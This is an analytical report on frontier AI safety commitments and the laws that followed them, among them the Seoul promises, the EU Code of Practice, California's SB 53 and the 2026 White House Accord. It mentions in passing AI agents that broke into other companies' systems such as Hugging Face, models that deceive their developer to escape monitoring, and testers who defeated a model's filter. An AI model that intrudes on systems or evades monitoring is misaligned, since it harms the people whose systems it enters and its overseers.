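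The reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. Mistral also failed, as did the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. The grades cover far more than the Seoul promises, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so low grades from it are unsurprising. But its account of the frameworks is consistent with SaferAI's. The institute acknowledged that five leading companies had published fuller documents, but complained that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

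An accusation that a company weakened a promise by rewriting it is harder to prove than the one against Google, where the parliamentarians could compare two dates. The critic has to show that the new version offers less protection, and the company can answer that the old one was unworkable and that it has explained the change. In most cases the Seoul text would support the company.

### How companies did on their earlier White House promises

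Companies also had a mixed record on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. A company received one point for an indicator only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

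The companies met 53% of the indicators on average (Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract of the journal version). OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. This gap doesn't show that membership improved their behaviour, since large developers with safety teams were more likely to join.

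Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 of the 16 showed no evidence of doing so. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The lower one must be closer to the truth, because no company met more than two of the three indicators, and even if the other five had all met two, the average would be only 21%. Some of the silence is sensible, because detailed descriptions of security measures can help thieves, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed something.

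The next lowest average, 34%, was for encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise the models.

The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies got full marks automatically because they did not make models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still better than the average on any other commitment. They had an industry standard for labelling that most of them had helped to develop, so they knew what the commitment required. Other commitments, such as the one to "advance privacy", were so vague that the researchers had to invent a test.

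A low score in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies did not promise the White House that they would publish evidence. The companies that signed at Seoul promised, with some exceptions, to tell the public what they were doing. Silence therefore counts more against a company under the Seoul commitments, which is an improvement on the earlier ones, though neither set made anyone responsible for checking compliance.

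### How an outside reviewer could check compliance

A company could fill this gap voluntarily by hiring an independent reviewer to check whether it follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review might work. The reviewer would first turn the framework into a list of what staff should have done. They would then look for evidence in internal reports, interviews and perhaps the company's technical systems, and report their findings to the board.

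A compliance reviewer at Larkfield, the invented developer whose biology experiment illustrated the Seoul paragraphs, would ask for the test results and their date. They would check that students with the filtered model completed 1.4 times as many steps as the others, and that managers had read the government institute's warning before releasing the model. If the results dated from after the release, Larkfield would have broken its framework. Judging whether a threshold of twice as many steps was sensible, or whether managers were right to leave the filter as it was, would require what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review. A company with a very weak framework could easily pass a compliance review.

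Finding a suitable reviewer is difficult. The four largest accounting firms are experienced with compliance and confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Specialists such as METR understand the models but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. The paper therefore suggests combining the two. In the most modest version, the company would hire an accounting firm once, announce that a review had taken place and delay nothing because of the findings. In the most thorough version, the review would take place every year, include technical evidence and a published summary, and delay certain releases until the company had fixed its most important failures.

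Companies have reasons to hesitate over outside reviews. Reviewers would see information that thieves and rivals want, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside firms at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take managers' time, which a small developer may not have. They can give false comfort, because a reviewer who hopes for next year's contract may prefer not to find a problem, and employees may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs or expect to profit from a release. Vague frameworks are a further obstacle, because a reviewer cannot check compliance with a framework that lists only what a company "may" do.

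In return, a favourable review would give regulators and customers a reason to believe the company. It could also ease race dynamics slightly by assuring rivals that the company follows its framework.

By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had committed to reviews of this kind. According to Stelling and colleagues, G42 promised a yearly external audit, and Anthropic promised a review roughly once a year that would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Neither company appears to have published any results. If either review was done privately, it may have helped the company's board, but it gave outsiders no more assurance than the promise did.

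A reviewer with access to Google's records could have settled part of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro by establishing which tests the company had finished by 25 March 2025 and what the results were. The reviewer could not have ruled on whether 22 days was too long to wait for the model card, because the Seoul text sets no deadline.

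## Laws that now require what the companies promised in Seoul

Companies that fell short of their Seoul promises have faced poor grades and open letters, but no penalties. Lawmakers have since begun to attach penalties to similar promises. The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York and Illinois followed with the RAISE Act and SB 315. All four rely on the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul.

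*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these four texts with the Seoul commitments and four others. It finds that all nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. This overlap counts in the summits' favor only if the laws drew on the Seoul commitments. They may have drawn on the companies' own policies instead, since some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised in Seoul.

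### The duties side by side

The table compares the Seoul commitments with the European, Californian and New York rules. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is much like the California and New York laws but requires outside audits from 2028.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
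| Publishing a framework | Promised | Full text to the EU's AI Office; public summary where necessary | Required | Required |
| Thresholds | Company sets its own | Company sets its own, but they must be measurable | Company describes its own | Company describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Duty to stop | Yes, "in the extreme" | Yes, unless the company judges the risks acceptable | Only if the company's framework contains one | No shutdown duty |
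| Incident reports | None | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | "As appropriate" | Outside testing, with exceptions | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any |
| Enforcer | None | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

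The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but leaves the method largely open. The Code's safety and security chapter describes one method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta has declined, but Zhang and colleagues point out that companies outside the Code must show by other means that they meet the same binding duties.

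On most points the chapter is stricter than the Seoul text. The Future of Life Institute's copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four dangers that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the company sets thresholds, which the Code calls "risk tiers". These must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model can already do. The company also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

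A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something the model can do or somebody defeats its safeguards. It then explains the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

These rules would make it harder for Larkfield, the invented developer from the Seoul example, to release its model Heron. The government's testers had defeated Heron's filter, which put the model back above Larkfield's own threshold, but the Seoul text still allowed the company to proceed. The Code calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, so Larkfield would have to explain to the AI Office why a trick that took two days to find fits within its safety margin. Larkfield would still decide whether to release Heron, but an official who could object would read its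 reasons.

Under the Code, companies can publish less than they promised in Seoul. Signatories give the AI Office their full framework but have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

SB 53 relies much more on publication. The signed text (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights. The duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as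 giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The company describes its approach to each of the ten subjects, and the act sets almost no minimum standards for that approach. The act itself also does not require anyone to stop. A company must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding on a release, and any promise it makes in that description becomes enforceable.

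Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days before its model card. SB 53 would have changed the dispute that followed, because it now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results by the day they deploy a new model. Google's "experimental" label might still have caused an argument, since the act exempts releases meant mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but that purpose would be hard to claim for a model that anyone could use.

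California's SB 53 is more lenient than the Seoul commitments on commercial secrets. It lets companies remove whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, while the Seoul text requires them to weigh their loss against the public's gain. Under SB 53, companies must still describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

### How California went from SB 1047 to SB 53

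State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's bills. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. According to CSIS, it placed duties on developers, the companies that supply their computing power, and auditors. Its most controversial provision was a "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. This went well beyond anything European negotiators had considered for the AI Act.

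The legislature passed SB 1047 that August despite heavy industry opposition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. SB 53, which he later signed, also selects models by the computing power used to train them, so its lighter duties probably had more to do with his change of mind. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

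Newsom had meanwhile asked three senior figures from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead an expert report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their models and independent experts could check what they published. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers and setting up a system for reporting harmful events.

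SB 53 begins with legislative findings that name this group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the key instruments of transparency. The legislature's sentence is nearly identical but omits the evaluations. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the experts had called third-party risk assessments essential.

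In July 2025, California legislators amended the bill to require companies to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the bill reached the governor, CSIS reports. New York's RAISE Act started with a similar requirement and lost it after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its version in SB 315, the first of these state laws to require an outside evaluator, which neither the Seoul companies nor the California legislature would accept.

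The governor's veto and the industry's opposition explain the weaker Californian law better than the companies' promises in Seoul do. The legislature approved the much stricter SB 1047 three months after the summit, so the promises had not persuaded most legislators that a law was unnecessary.

Seoul may still have influenced how strict the compromise was. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. If companies can block any bill much stricter than their existing practice, a summit that raises that practice would also raise the legal standard, but only to a level the companies had already accepted.

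### Where the duties came from

The best written evidence linking the Seoul promises to an American law is one sentence in SB 53, although the act never mentions Seoul. The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

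The sentence still depends on the spread of frameworks from three companies to twelve, which the Seoul summit helped bring about. A legislature could hardly have called frameworks an industry best practice if only three companies had them, at least not so confidently. The summit therefore very probably contributed to SB 53 by making frameworks common, although the legislators may never have read the summit text.

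The duty to have a framework, the thresholds and the promise to stop all come from company policies older than the Seoul commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes a first wave of policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that already combined thresholds with a commitment to halt if safeguards fell short. The summit got many more companies to accept these terms.

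Pistillo noticed in January 2025 that the second draft of the EU's Code and the Seoul text both contained the core elements of these company policies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* later compared the third draft, measure by measure, with the documents of more than a dozen companies and found matching passages. So many matches make company practice a likely source, but they can't show whether the drafters took an idea from a company or from the summit.

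The final safety chapter does not cite the Seoul commitments either, but some of its wording is close to theirs. The Seoul companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models (AGORA has the text). Signatories of the Code must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders, including governments, influences the decision to go ahead with a model. Such a request is much less common than one for red-teaming or good security, so the similarity is less likely to be a coincidence.

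The duty to explain changes, which the companies also accepted in Seoul, may come partly from the summit too. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed, and SB 53 requires companies to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But legislators could easily have thought of this without the summit, so it is weaker evidence of the summit's influence than the passage on outsiders.

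The Code names one institution that the Seoul summit helped to create, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When companies look for risks, they must take account of relevant information from the AI Office or from initiatives it endorses for this purpose. The Code gives the network as an example of such an initiative, so companies could have to consider its findings.

Bletchley also had some influence. Britain's 2023 paper on safety practices, which Pistillo quotes, recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The Seoul text briefly notes that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and the Code requires measurable tiers. In California, Bommasani and colleagues took their definition of artificial general intelligence from the International AI Safety Report,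 and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, reviewed their draft. Borrowing a definition is minor, but it shows that the experts behind California's law knew the summits' scientific report.

Several duties in these laws did not come from the Seoul commitments. The companies there did not promise to report accidents to a regulator, protect whistleblowers or pay fines. The European Parliament passed the AI Act two months before Seoul, and that text already required reports of serious incidents. The Code adds deadlines for them. California's incident reporting rules follow the advice of Bommasani and colleagues. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in American bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order.

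The Seoul summit did not cause Europe to regulate these models, because the AI Act already obliged developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and provided for a code of practice. But the summit probably helped to shape that code, since the Act required its drafters to take international approaches into account and they could draw on what companies had agreed in Seoul.

The link to Seoul is weaker still for New York and Illinois. Their laws resemble SB 53, and legislators had a more recent model than the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules in 2025, while states were debating their bills, and CSIS notes that the company explicitly intended it for legislators. Some provisions that resemble the Seoul commitments may have come from that proposal. The audits in the Illinois law go further than anything companies promised at a summit, so they are poor evidence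 that summits raised standards, even if they prove useful.

The laws now also influence the companies' frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on existing company policies and SB 53. A company writing its first framework today would have little reason to start from the Seoul text.

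### Who can punish a company

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Any fine would be for breaching the Act, because the Code has no penalties of its own.

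These powers largely fill the biggest gap in the Seoul commitments, which gave nobody the job of checking anything. Whether the Commission can use them well depends on its staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and for much higher pay to attract technical specialists. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example because it had hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although it had no law to enforce.

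The same experts had written the chapter with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, many far from the frontier. A small office reading hundreds of reports would have less time for the few that matter most. Raising the threshold might therefore improve safety, although it would look like deregulation.

California has no equivalent of the AI Office. Developers report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, and its size depends on how serious the violation is. A company risks a penalty if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement about the risks or its compliance,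 or breaks its own framework.

SB 53 does not give the attorney general a right to test models, so evidence that a company has broken its framework will often have to come from inside the company. The act protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on any investigation. The Seoul commitments gave employees nowhere to complain, but an employee who sees managers ignore a threshold can now go to the attorney general and sue if the company retaliates.

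SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could have its most dangerous model stolen and have no duty under the act to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting such thefts. SB 53 does cover one kind of incident even if nobody is hurt, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

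The maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer covered by the framework duty, and much less for the leading ones. A determined company could treat it as a cost of doing business, though several violations would add up, and a court case would bring more publicity than any open letter could. A federal law could also override the act, which matters because the White House has been trying to block state rules.

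### Whether the laws reward vague frameworks

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise very little. Suppose one developer writes that it "will" stop training when a model crosses a threshold, and another writes that it "may consider" stopping. If both keep training past the threshold, California can fine the first but would struggle to show that the second did anything wrong, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording.

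Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they studied already qualify important actions, including pauses in development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". They consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the act enforces compliance with a framework but does little to ensure its adequacy.

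Defenders of the law can point out that vague language predates it. In August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, xAI replaced a firm commitment to outside testing with a statement that it "may" do it. The bill was already before the legislature, so xAI might have been preparing for it, but companies also had good reasons to avoid firm commitments even when nobody could fine them.

The act also makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. If a developer changes "will" to "may" on an important point, it must publish the new version and justify the change. Unexplained edits like those xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025 would now break the law if they were material. But the 30-day limit would still let a company relax a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and tell the public about the new rule a few weeks later.

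The ban on misleading statements also helps a little, because a developer with an empty framework would risk breaking the law by telling customers that strict rules govern its releases.

Europe's Code offers the best reply, because a signatory can't satisfy the AI Office with "may consider". It must set measurable tiers and justify how it uses them. METR's example shows that a company could write a single document for both the Code and SB 53. If the company published that document in California, the state's attorney general could hold it to the precise limits it wrote for the AI Office. But the company isn't obliged to do this, and could instead send the AI Office the detailed version in confidence and publish a less detailed one in California.

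The objection is therefore strong against SB 53 and much weaker against the Code. California could answer most of it by requiring measurable thresholds, as the EU does, but letting companies choose them. Audits like those Illinois requires could also help, provided auditors are free to report when a framework is too vague to check.

### South Korea's law and the Chinese commitments

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months later, in December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much like the first paragraph of the Seoul commitments, it requires companies whose systems took very large amounts of computing power to train to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also submit the results to the science ministry. But the act does not require a published safety framework or a promise to stop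 if risks can't be reduced enough, and its fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

Korea passed the act after hosting the Seoul summit, but this timing alone is weak evidence that the summits raised standards. Korean legislators had been working on AI bills since before Bletchley, and much of the act concerns promoting the industry. The summit may have encouraged them to finish, or to include a clause on the most powerful systems, but showing this would take an earlier draft without the clause or testimony from the people who negotiated it.

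China is a useful comparison because its government signed neither Seoul text. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 17 companies that made safety commitments through China's industry alliance in December 2024, the month of the Korean vote, promised tests that included red-teaming. Pistillo adds that they promised to define "realistic" baselines for safety risks, which are close to the Seoul thresholds, and describes the two initiatives as similar.

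An updated version of the alliance's text appeared at the World AI Conference in July 2025. In it, signatories promised to pay more attention to the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five more companies joined. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyber-attacks, but it did not publish the results.

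The Seoul text could have inspired the Chinese one, since it came seven months earlier and a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had signed it. But Chinese companies already had domestic reasons to promise tests before release. Chinese regulators have required security assessments since August 2023, before the Bletchley summit. These assessments mainly concern content, so they explain the promise to test much better than they explain the later attention to catastrophic misuse.

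Chinese researchers have also moved closer to the kind of framework that companies adopted in Seoul. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that a model should not cross. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory. If China did so, it would have much the same rule as California without having endorsed the Seoul Declaration, and the summit could hardly be credited with more than helping to popularise the idea.

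## Deregulation in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom since Paris

While some legislatures were making safety frameworks compulsory, the Trump administration tried to stop American states from regulating AI, the EU postponed a large part of its AI Act, and Britain still had no bill on frontier AI two years after its government had promised one. The European change is the easiest to measure because it moved dates in a statute, whereas the American and British cases mostly concern laws that were blocked or never introduced.

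### The American campaign against state laws

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*), but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. After that, new binding rules came mainly from the states, so the administration could deregulate much further only by overriding state rules.

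House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which officials proposed keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules but said the federal government should not interfere with prudent ones. They also complained that the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, but they did not list the AI summits.

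In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge them in court. He also told the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state laws and make the states that had them ineligible for part of their federal broadband funding.

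Trump argued that America was in a race with adversaries, that 50 sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models. He did not mention any summit or argue that companies' promises made state laws unnecessary.

The complaint about 50 sets of rules is much stronger for a small company that sells a hiring tool nationwide than for a frontier developer. The state laws on frontier AI are much alike, and California requires only very large developers to publish a safety framework. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on CCIA's assumption that companies would adopt AI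 faster.

By the end of November 2026 the campaign had produced no statute, and no court had ruled on its legal theories. It may still have affected two states. Utah's HB 286 would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much like California's SB 53. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter is probably the clearest example of federal pressure helping to stop a frontier safety rule. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

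In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one based on giving people notice. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, and the state acted before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But the Colorado law covered ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring, so we can learn little from its replacement about the severe risks that companies addressed in Seoul. Two months after Colorado acted, Illinois passed its law on frontier AI despite Trump's order.

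Members of Congress also tried to combine federal duties with limits on the states. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. In December, Fiefia said of such a freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

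In July the same two representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have barred states from adding requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the state laws on frontier AI. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began to rewrite the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

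### A voluntary federal threshold

In spring 2026 the administration began to worry more about AI systems that can carry out cyber-attacks. In early May it was reportedly considering clearing new models before their release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was much milder. He told the National Security Agency to decide how capable of cyber-attacks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

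Accounts of the earlier drafts differ. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that one proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the draft that the White House shelved in late May as nearly identical to the final order. They may be describing different drafts. If The Next Web is right, the White House replaced mandatory testing with voluntary testing within weeks.

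The order goes further in one respect than anything governments agreed after Seoul, because the US now plans an official threshold for one danger. But the tests behind it are classified, and a developer whose model crosses it has no new legal duty. In early August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The officials kept those rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), so outsiders can't check who follows them.

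### The White House Accord of September 2026

That summer AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, most notably Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to Musk's SpaceX. On a single page, they promised to take four steps:

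1. monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the job of making sure that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended;
4. appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all this.

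The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

All six companies had already accepted the Seoul commitments, so the two texts are easy to compare. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the Accord's wording.

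| | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 20 by February 2025, from six countries | Six, all American |
| Dangers | Severe risks, which each company identifies | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that enter systems in unintended ways |
| Published safety framework | Promised | Not promised |
| Thresholds | Company sets its own | None |
| Promise to stop | Yes, "in the extreme" | None; companies promise to fix problems |
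| Outside checks | "As appropriate" | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Internal oversight | Company assigns roles and resources | Dedicated team and independent board committee |
| Enforcer | None | None |

The Accord is stronger than the Seoul text on oversight because each company now promises to work with an auditor. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the Accord does not specify a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

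An auditor who visited Larkfield, the invented developer from the Seoul example, could report that the filter on its model Heron does not work as intended, because government testers got around it in two days. Larkfield would then have promised to fix the filter. But the auditor would have no threshold against which to judge the remaining risk, and Larkfield would not have promised to withhold Heron until the filter was fixed. When the six companies signed the Accord, they neither withdrew their Seoul promises nor renewed the promise to stop.

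A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that a signatory that breaks its promise could face a claim for deceptive practices, or action by the securities regulator if it has misled investors. Customers could write the four steps into their contracts, and courts could come to treat them as the ordinary standard of care. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law on deceptive practices, was already investigating several AI companies. Such cases would depend on what a company told the public, so it would be hard to bring one against a company that says very little about its controls.

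Two months after the signing, the companies had mostly agreed on dates. Officials met all six on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for putting their controls in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to have" a board committee meet to review whether they are complying.

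This timetable is faster than the one in Seoul, which gave companies almost nine months to publish a document. But CNA lists no date for publishing the auditors' findings. If the auditors report only to the companies, the public will find it harder to check whether companies keep to the Accord than whether they kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework, even though an auditor can see far more than someone reading a framework can.

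### What the EU delayed and what it kept

The EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the earlier dates come from the original Act.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
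| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The postponed duties would have required a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and allow for human oversight from August 2026. The company now has 16 more months to comply. During that time, an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects can still use older laws on discrimination and data protection, but can't rely on these safeguards.

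The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards setting out how companies should comply were late. Many countries had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. These were good practical reasons, since companies can hardly design products to meet unfinished standards. The delay also fitted the Commission's plan to cut paperwork, announced before the Paris summit. No summit declaration was among the Commission's reasons, and the late standards would have been a problem whatever Macron had promised in Paris.

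Frontier model developers got no such delay, and the Commission's power to enforce their duties began on schedule, six days after the Omnibus came into force. The Omnibus would have changed very little for Larkfield and Heron.

The EU's choice of which rules to postpone counts against the idea that voluntary commitments persuaded it to deregulate. It postponed rules for recruiters, banks and makers of medical devices, most of whom had promised nothing at a summit. If the commitments had been the reason, the obvious duties to drop would have been those for frontier models, which overlap most with what companies promised in Seoul. A simpler explanation for keeping the duties for general-purpose models is that they already applied and companies could use the Code of Practice to meet them, so late standards were not a reason for delay.

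### The British bill that has not appeared

Britain had no binding rules on frontier AI to repeal. Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and in July 2024 the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

Whether failing to introduce the promised law counts as deregulation depends on how firm the promise was. Ministers had published no bill to withdraw, and no company was released from an existing duty. But without the law, the standard is lower than it would have been, and developers could plan for that.

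Ministers have usually answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI where people use it. This works reasonably well for a medical device or a lending tool, which already has a regulator, but less well for a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon, because no regulator is responsible for the model itself. Ritchie and colleagues suspect that the government feared losing American investment, which would explain why it went so long without producing the bill it had promised.

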